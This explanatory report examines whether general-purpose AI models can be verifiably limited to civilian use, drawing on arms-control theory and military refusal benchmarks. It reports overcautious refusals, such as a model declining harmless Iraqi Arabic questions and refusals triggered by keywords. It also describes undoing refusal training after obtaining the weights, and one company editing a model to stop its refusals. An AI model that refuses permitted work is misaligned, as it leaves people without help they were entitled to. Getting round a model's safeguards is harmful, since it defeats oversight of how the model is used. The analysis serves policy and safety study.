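# Can a general-purpose AI system be verifiably restricted to civilian use?

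## What a civilian-only restriction promises and whom it must stop

A civilian-only restriction is meant to keep an AI system out of military work while leaving it free for other work. States, companies and campaigners have proposed such restrictions for capable AI models. Some proposals put the barrier inside the model, others in the software around it or in the rules about who may use which copy. How developers make and distribute the models partly determines whether any of these barriers would stop an army, and whether a foreign government could confirm that it does.

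A single general-purpose model can translate a letter, summarise a report, describe a photograph and write a program, though nobody built it for any of those jobs in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which turns an input into an output, from the system people use, which adds components such as a chat window, web access and filters. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such software.

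### Weights, training and access

A model of this sort is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Training adjusts the strength of each connection, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and change the model.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model picks up whatever the data contain, including both poetry and ballistics. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, whereas some researchers have fine-tuned highly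 capable models with as few as 1,000 examples drawn from a stronger model. Adding a restriction by fine-tuning therefore costs far less than building the model.

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and customers reach it over a network. The provider can see requests, block a customer and correct a fault for everybody at once. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, and its developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than a year at the end of 2025.

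### Four ways to restrict a model

The most common way to restrict a model to civilian use is to train it to refuse military requests. People rate the model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer, so the model learns to decline requests for help with, say, choosing targets. A developer can also specialise a model, for example by training it to do hospital paperwork and refuse all other requests. Refusal training changes how the model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. How often a given model refuses has to be measured, and users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by rewording the request.

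A more radical approach is to deprive the model of military knowledge. Data filtering removes material on a subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it, and unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses a chosen skill. Both require someone to decide what counts as military knowledge, which is hard when the same text on blast injuries is useful to both an ambulance crew and an army surgeon. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering very large datasets is costly and error-prone, that unlearning has so far been hard to do robustly, and that removing a skill also removes its legitimate uses.

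Tool restriction leaves the model unchanged and limits what it can reach. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) argues for this approach for weapons such as drones, on the grounds that when the aim is to limit what an AI may command, the problem is often its connection to critical parts of the machine rather than the AI itself. Inspectors could then leave most of a drone's software secret and examine only the part that releases weapons, tracing where its orders come from. The equivalent for a general-purpose model would be to deny it live reconnaissance data or any link to fire control. This works less well for a model that produces text, because a staff officer can read its advice on one screen and type the order on another.

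The last method is to run separate civilian and military deployments, with copies or versions of the system in different places under different rules. The United States already does something like this. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, with a specialised military version of Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for *Fortune* that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were to join it at the end of August 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) puts the platform's users at 3 million civilian and military personnel. According to the trade publication Army Recognition, Google has stressed that only unclassified data will pass through the system and that prompts from it will not train the company's public models. This separation keeps military data out of the public product, but it does little to stop military users from using that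 product, which a civilian-only promise would require.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call for a much deeper separation, in which military systems would not use commercial models and commercial models would not contain personal data. Their reasons concern security more than disarmament. Nobody can trace all the data and labour that went into a commercial model, so an adversary may have planted a weakness in it. The personal data it contains may also help a foreign intelligence service choose people to watch or attack. They ask governments to assess whether military-only models can be built without commercial sources. Even if they can, building them would not show that an army had stopped using commercial models.

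### Ability, behaviour and use

"This model is civilian" can mean that it cannot do military work, that it will not, or that nobody uses it for such work. These are promises about ability, behaviour and use, and people often confuse them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* separately lists claims about a system's capabilities, its propensities, and its uses once it is running, all of which a state might want to confirm.

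Data filtering and unlearning aim to limit what a model can do. If they succeed, anyone who later obtains the weights gets a model that still lacks knowledge of the restricted subject. Tool restriction offers a weaker promise of the same type, since the installed system cannot do the work but the model might be able to do it elsewhere with other tools. Refusal training aims to limit how the model behaves. Separate deployments and contract terms aim to limit how it is used, which concerns people and organisations as much as software.

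One of these promises can hold while another is broken. The promise of use holds as long as no army uses the model, even if the model can answer detailed questions about artillery. But it is broken if a supply corps uses a model to schedule its lorries, even if that model refuses every question about weapons. No refusal test would reveal this breach, because a scheduling request contains nothing to refuse.

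### Whom the restriction must stop

An outside user of a hosted model can do little except send it requests. The provider can filter those requests and the model's answers, look for patterns of abuse, and close the user's account. This is the easiest kind of user for refusal training to stop, though even these users sometimes get past it.

A paying customer can connect the model to its own software and data, and some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The provider knows who pays the bill but may not know whom the customer works for. A contractor that plans routes for an army can send much the same requests as one that plans them for a supermarket.

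A foreign army can get a model's weights by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a hosted one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Once it has the weights, the army can run the model on its own computers without anyone's permission. It faces no outside filter there, and no provider can close its account. The remaining obstacle is the model's tamper resistance, which is the work needed to restore an ability or behaviour that the developer removed.

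The hardest adversary to stop is the state that declares its system civilian. Ordinary safeguards all rely on an operator who wants them to work, and here the operator is the party under suspicion. The state owns the model, the computers and the records, so it doesn't need to defeat the restriction. It can keep an unrestricted copy from before the refusal training, show visitors the restricted one, and write the logs itself. It can also put pressure on employees who might talk, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protecting whistleblowers from their own government as a design problem.

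An inspecting state also cannot verify compliance by testing the other state's public products. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests would miss every non-public deployment, and that a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and make the system appear compliant. Existing arrangements provide little basis for verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes current AI commitments as resting on self-verification, and argues that military applications need checks by several parties.

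### How far "civilian" stretches

Even if the operator is honest, someone must decide which uses are civilian. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". Arms-control scholars would say that the technology has low distinguishability, meaning that its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones.

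Logistics is hard to classify as civilian or military, because deciding which lorry goes where sounds civilian, but an army cannot move without it. GovCIO Media's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale* reports that the Pentagon official Emil Michael sorted GenAI.mil's functions into office tasks, intelligence work such as analysing satellite data, and "warfighting", with logistics planning and modelling as the example of warfighting.

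The line between civilian and military use is no clearer for satellite imagery. A system that can count containers in a port can also count vehicles at a barracks, and Medill on the Hill (2026) lists image analysis among the ways the US military already uses AI to plan and conduct operations. The trade magazine Defense and Munitions expected the military version of Gemini to serve only clerical and office purposes, at least at first, but it also lists processing satellite images and auditing computer code for security among the platform's capabilities.

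Auditing code is also dual-use. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers can break in using the same list of vulnerabilities that defenders need for repairs. Translation is dual-use too, though it seems even more harmless. A model that translates a patient's letter can also translate an intercepted message. A model that helps a city hospital decide whom to treat first can do the same in a field hospital, where good triage returns soldiers to the front. One could reasonably call that use humanitarian, military, or both.

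Training data raises the same problem. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that the personal data companies collect for advertising and search is also useful for surveillance and targeting, so a model may gain military uses from data that nobody thought of as military.

A civilian-only rule can restrict either tasks or users, and each choice has a drawback. If the rule bans targeting, a filter can look for that in a request, but the army can still use the system to manage its lorries. A ban on all work for the armed forces would cover the lorries, but the request itself would not show whether the ban applies.

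### State A's declaration

For example, State A might declare that a general-purpose model in a named data centre serves only hospitals and freight companies, and its rival, State B, might want to check. In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations, and B would have to do this without relying on A's goodwill.

A's declaration is a promise about how the model will be used, not about what it can do, and a model that reads medical scans and plans freight could probably do a good deal for an army. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI into parts that apply here. B would have to establish that the model and its outputs come from where A says they do, and that the model has the properties A claims. It would also have to account for whatever else the chips in the building are doing. Finally, it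 would have to satisfy itself that A has no hidden data centre, because even a perfect inspection of the named building would not reveal a second copy of the weights elsewhere.

Some researchers hope to build part of the answer into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that suitable hardware could let a state guarantee that its civilian AI runs only in known civilian data centres. This would be valuable to B, but it would establish only where the model runs. An army could still send a freight order to the named data centre over a network, and the order could look like any other. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses this concern about nominally civilian computers. It notes that states may often be content to let their intelligence services find the other side's military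 sites, but that some high-risk military uses may have no easily detectable site. Confirming that civilian computers do no such work would then require checking all their uses.

Two further things make B's task harder. First, Baker and colleagues study methods for activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Second, a thorough inspection would expose the requests in A's data centre, which contain patient records and freight firms' business information, and the weights, which are worth stealing. A therefore has legitimate reasons to refuse such an inspection, though it may also have bad ones.

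Undoing any restriction A offers should be harder for an adversary than getting the same military help some other way, and B must be able to verify the restriction. Requiring certainty would set the standard for verification too high. Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it caught a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. Mittelsteadt adds that a check that falls short of this standard can still discourage cheating if it leaves the cheater unsure of getting away with it.

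A restriction can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose A has filtered military knowledge out of its model's training data, and the gap is expensive to fill. The restriction holds, perhaps even against A's own military. But B sees only that the model answers military questions badly, and cannot easily tell whether the knowledge is missing or hidden. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for reliable verification by other parties. Suppose instead that A publishes the weights of a model with refusal training and lets B compare them with the copy in the data centre. B can confirm that the two are identical and watch the model refuse. This is about as good a check on that copy as B could get, but it does little to reassure B if A's army can undo the refusal training a week later.

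## Theories of why dual-use technology resists arms control

State B's problem, that any check good enough to catch cheating would also expose A's secrets, is familiar from older arms negotiations. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) builds a theory around it. Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet governments have managed to limit warships, missiles and nuclear programmes, so dual use alone cannot explain why other negotiations fail. They argue that, all else being equal, including politics, the prospects for agreement depend on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and on how widely armies and industry use the technology.

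### Detection and disclosure

An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to notice a violation, but not so much that a rival learns where to strike. Vaynman and Volpe call these the detection and disclosure constraints and tie each to one property of the technology.

Distinguishability determines how closely a state must look to detect a violation. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical difference, such as the heavy guns and armour that a battleship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is the development pathway, meaning whether military and civilian versions come from the same designs and production lines. The third is whether armies deploy the technology in different places or patterns from civilian owners. The fourth is how quickly someone could convert a civilian item to military use, since slow conversion gives other states time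 to notice.

Integration, meaning how widely a technology is used within armies and the civilian economy, determines how much an inspection reveals. An inspector who examines one type of drone may learn the weak points of other drones, see unrelated weapons on the same base, and estimate how many drones the country could build in a war. If civilian firms also rely on the technology, the inspector may learn trade secrets. A country risks less by allowing inspections of a technology with few uses. For instance, a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about the country's tanks.

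### The four combinations

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed character over time, so the data set has 29 episodes.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Support, as graded by Vaynman and Volpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Best prospects, with few technical obstacles | 2 | 2 strong |
| Low | Low | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
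| High | High | Agreement is possible with limited inspections or none | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Low | High | "Dead zone": states reject most forms of agreement | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

The most persuasive evidence comes from the history of ballistic missiles and space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. US intelligence had reported two years earlier that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. Over the following years both militaries moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. By 1971 US analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments later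 agreed to limits on long-range missiles in the SALT treaties. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets rather than to better spy satellites.

Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. In the 1960s US officials were confident that they could recognise a weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no verification provisions. A decade later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Armies had come to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies used them too. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans struggled to prove it harmless. Inspecting spacecraft closely enough to settle such questions would have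 created what the Reagan administration called an "unacceptable risk". The same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress, so their rivalry alone cannot easily explain why those talks failed.

The remaining combinations allow different kinds of agreement. Warships are in wide use but easy to recognise, so the parties to the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could rely on their own intelligence services to watch each other's shipyards. Civil nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from a weapons programme but isolated from the rest of the economy, which helps explain why governments let inspectors in.

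Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support, but they both scored the technologies and graded the fit, so the figure deserves some caution. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. For one of them, motor vehicles, their summary records no agreement but does not record that states considered one, so the missing treaty may reflect a lack of interest. Modern biological and chemical technology receive the same scores (hard to distinguish, rare in armies and common in industry), yet Vaynman and Volpe place biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect. The theory's two variables alone do not seem to determine what happens when a technology is widespread in industry but not in the army.

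### Where a general-purpose model falls

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that only improves other weapons, as electricity does, or only supports an army, as communications do. They note that including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger, because most would fall in the dead zone and no treaty limits any of them, but states would also have gained little by limiting them. They therefore extrapolate their conclusion about AI from drones, satellites and cyber weapons.

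A state's freight companies and its army could run the same file of weights, so there would be no physical difference to look for. Both uses begin with the same pretraining and can run in the same kind of data centre. Converting a civilian system to military use may require only a change of user or fine-tuning on a small set of examples. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest that AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian systems from months to hours.

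The integration of military and civilian AI is also high and rising. According to Fried, in July 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company authorized to run its model on classified US government networks. It also sells models to ordinary businesses. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe cite this overlap in rejecting proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors learn little about the rest of an army, but inspectors of a general-purpose model might learn about algorithms, training data and how both the army and industry use them.

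In an earlier article, Vaynman and Volpe suggested that states might do better to regulate what other states do with dual-use technologies than what they possess. A state would then watch for a forbidden act, such as an attack on a power grid, without having to inspect another state's data centre. They acknowledge the drawback that the watching state could respond only after the damage was done.

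### Ambiguity from training data to deployment

"AI" covers chips, data, models and finished weapons, and military and civilian uses are easier to tell apart for some of these than for others. Hickey (2024), who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* at OpenAI, takes the two variables from Vaynman and Volpe, rates distinguishability at each stage of a model's development and use, and argues that it varies greatly from one stage to the next.

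A model's inputs are the hardest to classify as civilian or military. Hickey rates the ease of telling the two apart as very low for algorithms, low for data, and low to medium for computing power. Fine-tuning data can be more revealing than pretraining data because there is less of it and it has a narrower purpose. A set of labelled pictures of missile launchers, for example, would suggest a military use. Computing power can be traced, partly because only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Chips for battlefield equipment also tend to favour durability over speed, but military researchers and intelligence analysts can use the same chips as anyone else.

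Distinguishability at the level of capabilities falls as models become more general. Hickey illustrates this with Aegis, a US missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. Hickey says that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported a US plan to deploy Aegis because it posed little threat to Russian missiles. Its narrow capabilities made it credible that Washington was worried about Iran. Software that generalises from one kind of missile to another would be less reassuring, although Hickey concedes that the interceptors would still need changing.

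Military and civilian uses of AI are easier to tell apart when they involve equipment. Hickey rates this distinguishability as high for hardware and medium for software. A missile is recognisable as a missile whatever model guides it, whereas a planning assistant becomes military when a staff officer uses it.

Hickey proposes a conversion rate for deployment. If civilian capability improves by *x* per cent and military capability improves by *y* per cent as a result, the rate is *y*/*x*. A value near 1 means that civilian progress adds almost equally to military strength, and that the two are hard to distinguish. In July 2024 Hickey judged the rate low, without measuring it, because models were too unreliable for many military settings. The Pentagon has since given millions of its staff access to commercial models, so that judgement now looks dated, although adoption is not the same as military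 strength.

Hickey offers four remedies, drawn from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km:

- States could agree red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves, or keep military models narrow.
- They could share test results under a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. Each would test the other's models, with allies going first.
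- They could use AI to sift satellite images and other intelligence for signs of a violation.
- They could limit the weapons into which anyone may put a model.

Only the last of these builds on a difference that an inspector can already see. The missile treaty is an awkward precedent for the others, because Vaynman and Volpe class its missiles as easy to distinguish, which models are not. If A presented the right model, mutual testing would show B what it can do, but not who uses it. Hickey also accepts that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon contains, because its owner can easily change the software. Limits on weapons may well be worth having, but they would leave a promise about a general-purpose model in a data centre unverified.

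### Would insulation help?

If shared technology is the problem, one response is to insulate military systems from commercial models, and commercial models from personal data, as Khlaaf and colleagues propose. They argue that policymakers have concentrated on whether models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where armies already use AI.

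Khlaaf and colleagues' starkest examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to support targeting in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model. Their evidence on commercial models consists mainly of proposals and advertising. Microsoft pitched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to the US military as a battlefield tool, and the contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public information. This evidence shows that companies want to sell models for such work, but it does not show how well the models do it.

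The argument about personal data is stronger. US restrictions on selling Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries do not cover models trained on that data, even though outsiders can sometimes extract the data by querying the model. Unlearning has not reliably prevented such extraction, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which it made the deleted data easier to reconstruct. They concede that even a purely military model would make mistakes and could leak its training data.

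Insulation would separate military AI from civilian AI by giving military models their own data, suppliers and networks, so the two would be developed and deployed differently. But B might not be able to tell them apart. An isolated military data centre could look much like a bank's, and A's army could still open an account with the civilian service.

In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe want states to deliberately make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Military AI could run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or carry a technical watermark. They propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies set such standards, and expect firms to join for access to government contracts and other markets. They cite the missile silo as a precedent, since it was a policy choice that happened to make missiles recognisable.

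The comparison also exposes a weakness of watermarks. An army put its missiles in silos to protect them from attack, so giving up the silos would have made the missiles more vulnerable. It could leave out a watermark without any military disadvantage. A watermark would identify the military systems that A admits to having, but an unmarked system could be either civilian or a concealed military one. A distinguishing feature is useful to B only if A's army would be worse off without it.

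Khlaaf and colleagues may have inadvertently identified a reason for an army to avoid commercial models of its own accord, which is the belief that an enemy has planted weaknesses in them. So far the US military has mostly chosen to use them, and Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, lists the blurring of civil and military boundaries among current trends.

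Insulation might help more by lowering integration. If A's army did not use the civilian model, inspecting that model would reveal much less about the army, so A could more easily allow it. But industry would still use the model everywhere. AI would then have the same scores as chemistry and biology, of which only chemistry has an inspection regime.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole enterprise. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that applying it to AI is a "category error". AI is a general capability that makes other things possible. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with "no inspectable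 change in inventory". States compete over chips, electricity and engineers, none of which, in their view, lends itself to inspections or ceilings. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument, and the authors edited it.)

Dodge and Hochberg add a political argument that would apply even if the technical problem were solved. They argue that American courts and companies would enforce a treaty at home, whereas China's leadership could ignore it, as Germany ignored the Treaty of Versailles. The honest party would then lose both capability and knowledge of the forbidden technology. They would rather have the United States and its allies keep their advantage by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and they say this advantage could last five to ten years.

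The point about inventories is correct, and it rules out any plan to cap the number of models. But a civilian-only promise limits a use rather than a quantity, like a pledge not to divert nuclear fuel from power stations. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that the inputs can't be inspected is also hard to reconcile with their own policy. They admit that some chips get past current controls, but a state that hopes to deny a rival chips has to find out where the chips go.

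### What visible computing clusters can restore

The most serious reply is based on chips. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts software, which leaves nothing to weigh or count, with computing, which has a measurable footprint. Daley (2026) develops the idea in *Proving the Negative*, published in the defence publication War on the Rocks. The clusters of chips that train leading models are physical installations that need power and cooling and depend on a fragile supply chain. Daley considers them harder to see than missile silos but easier to see than biotechnology.

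Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Each country would get warning of what the other was building without having to stop its own work. Daley thinks both might want this as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

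This answers part of Dodge and Hochberg's objection, because a large training run can be counted even if a model's uses cannot. But the size of a run doesn't show whether it is civilian or military, and Daley acknowledges that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms get more from the same chips and a finished model can gain abilities by spending longer on each answer. Fine-tuning a civilian model for an army could fall far below any threshold.

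Better monitoring may not make agreement more likely. Records of chip use could reveal how fast a laboratory works or how much computing a country could mobilise in a crisis, and AI makes such inferences easier. An inspected state that fears this offers less data, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement there use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Daley recalls that in 1963 Moscow offered three nuclear inspections a year while Washington asked for seven, and that neither side based its number on science alone. The proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring channel should show whether the state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and that the inspected state should be able to check what was sent. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state.

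### Predictions for states A and B

The theory places State A's model in the dead zone because the model is widely used and hard to distinguish from a military one. It predicts that B will be unable to confirm A's declaration from outside. Satellite images and electricity records may show how much computing power A has, but B would need to see users and requests to learn whether an order came from a supermarket or an army. A method that could identify military use without such access would count against the prediction.

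The theory predicts that A will refuse that access, or restrict it until B can no longer use it to check A's declaration. Because the technology is highly integrated, this holds even if A is honest. The prediction would fail if inspectors could check the declaration while learning almost nothing else, since the breadth of the technology's use would then matter much less.

The technical restrictions on the model affect how quickly A's army could convert it to military use. If the army can turn the hospital and freight model into a useful military one within a day, B gets no warning. If conversion takes months and a great deal of money, the model becomes more distinguishable from a military one, provided that B can confirm the restriction is real and that the army has no comparable model of its own.

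Any verified agreement between A and B should therefore cover something narrower than the use of a general-purpose model, such as a type of weapon or a large training run. A working, verified civilian-only agreement would be the clearest evidence against the theory. Its absence would be weaker evidence for the theory, because A and B might also fail to agree for the political reasons Dodge and Hochberg give.

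## Experiments on restricting a model after it has been trained

The time State A's army would need to convert a civilian model depends on how well the model's restrictions withstand further changes, which researchers have tested on real models. Most of these experiments test restrictions added after pretraining, when the model has already learned from any military material in its data. A developer can then train the model to refuse military requests or try to make it forget that material.

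### How refusal training works

Refusal training starts with a policy on which requests the model should decline. Staff, or another model, write sample requests, including some that break the policy and some that only appear to. They pair each request with a suitable reply, which may be a refusal or a full answer. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make each paired reply more probable. Preference tuning usually follows. People or a scoring model rank several replies to the same request, and further training makes the best ones more probable. The developer then tests the model on new requests and adds examples to correct harmful answers and needless refusals.

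A model trained to refuse certain requests also declines others that resemble them, so it may decline a harmless request that uses the same words.

Refusal training also requires the model to detect a difference between military and civilian requests, but a supply corps's scheduling request looks the same as a civilian one. At best, the developer can train the model to refuse requests that mention soldiers or weapons.

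### What models refuse when soldiers ask

The most direct evidence on military requests comes from EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the US military. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse soldiers' questions, because such refusals give an army a reason to buy specialised models.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 queries that US Army veterans wrote without AI assistance. The main writer had served 20 years in the special forces. The queries had to be realistic, common, and likely to be refused by current models, so the results overstate how often a model would refuse in ordinary military work. Software searched each reply for typical refusal phrases, and a judge model then decided whether the reply was a refusal,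 an evasion or an admission of ignorance. Two other judge models agreed with its verdicts at least 98.6% of the time, but nobody had yet checked the judges against human labels.

The public models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of the queries. The table shows some of the results. Blank replies and admissions of ignorance make up the remainder.

| Model | Answered | Evaded | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
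| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% |

None of these general-purpose models came with a promise of civilian use. The differences reflect each developer's own choices about what is harmful, and they also depend on settings. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the queries when it replied immediately, but only 16.6% when it reasoned first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the queries, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters outside the model that a provider could easily remove for a military customer. If A offered a refusal rate as evidence, B would need to know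 which settings and filters had produced it.

### A military model that refuses soldiers

EdgeRunner had already shown how little work it takes to specialise a civilian model. In October 2025, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, described a military version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They collected military documents and web pages, and used language models to turn them into 1.6 million questions and answers and to discard the poor ones. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the result. The finished model can run on a laptop with no network connection. (Chinese military researchers had earlier built their own model, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's open-weight models.)

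The company compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then one of the best hosted models, on four tests: 180 questions on infantry and related combat work, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. Both models took each test at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven.

A tie means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and the smaller tests could miss large differences. EdgeRunner 20B had a 39% higher error rate than GPT-5 on the cyber test at medium effort, and this counted as a tie. The claim that the model matches GPT-5 is therefore strongest for general military knowledge, where the test was large and it did significantly better than GPT-5 at two of the three effort levels. The company also wrote the tests and keeps them private, though it offers US military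 staff and civil servants an audit. The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. On six public tests of subjects such as science and mathematics, only one of 18 comparisons with the original gpt-oss-20b showed a significant loss.

Yet the same model refused 96.7% of the veterans' 221 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the civilian model it came from. Training on 1.6 million military records had taught it a lot about military work without changing what it refused to answer. The company later edited the model, which raised its answer rate from 3.0% to 69.5% and cut its scores on other military tasks by an average of about 2%.

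The two sets of results are consistent because the tests covered different kinds of questions. The four knowledge tests covered subjects such as doctrine, battlefield medicine and security procedures, while the veterans chose questions that a model might refuse as unsafe. The model's refusals depended on whether a question seemed harmful, not on whether it was military. An army could therefore have used EdgeRunner 20B for planning, maintenance and medical advice without removing its refusals, and the model could have refused a civilian who asked about a subject that seemed harmful.

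### Battle plans, military law and Iraqi Arabic

Two tests by university researchers who were not selling a military model gave similar results. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions they had written about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They removed violent wording by hand so that models would not refuse simply because of a keyword. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, although some questions were about when troops may open fire or how many civilian deaths an attack may risk. Some of the few refusals still seemed to depend on vocabulary. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined questions containing terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent", even when the questions were about the lawful limits on force.

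Multiple-choice questions about rules are an easy test, since the correct answer usually favours restraint. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to military work in *WARBENCH*. In January and February 2026, they asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 battle scenarios, which were based on conflicts since 1945 with the names of countries and places removed. Every model refused less than a fifth of the scenarios. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%. The three large open-weight models refused between 2.9% and 5.1%, and the three small ones at most 1.5%.

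OpenAI's models responded very differently to the veterans' queries, of which GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. The model versions differed, which could explain some of the gap, but the selection of queries probably explains more. A scenario about positioning troops resembles history or a war game, whereas the veterans had set out to find questions that models treat as dangerous.

In *WARBENCH*, the three hosted models refused the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the 13 from the former Soviet Union, which Li and colleagues describe as equally violent. They attribute the difference to filters for politically sensitive subjects. Thirteen scenarios is a small sample, and such filters could explain the difference only if the models recognised the conflicts, whose names the researchers had removed. Still, violence alone does not explain which scenarios the models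 refused.

A newer model made the opposite error when its safeguard blocked harmless questions in an ordinary civilian task. *Mizan* (2026), which tests how well models understand Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi civic life, included 50 comprehension questions in the dialect. Claude Fable 5 declined six of them (12%), citing restrictions on harmful "cyber" content. It declined none of the questions in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems declined no questions at all.

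B could easily run tests like these on A's model, but they would show only how it behaves. To restrict what the model can do, A would have to remove the knowledge itself.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning uses two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, and the retain set represents everything the model should still be able to do. The developer trains the model until it does badly on the forget set while still performing about as well as before on the retain set.

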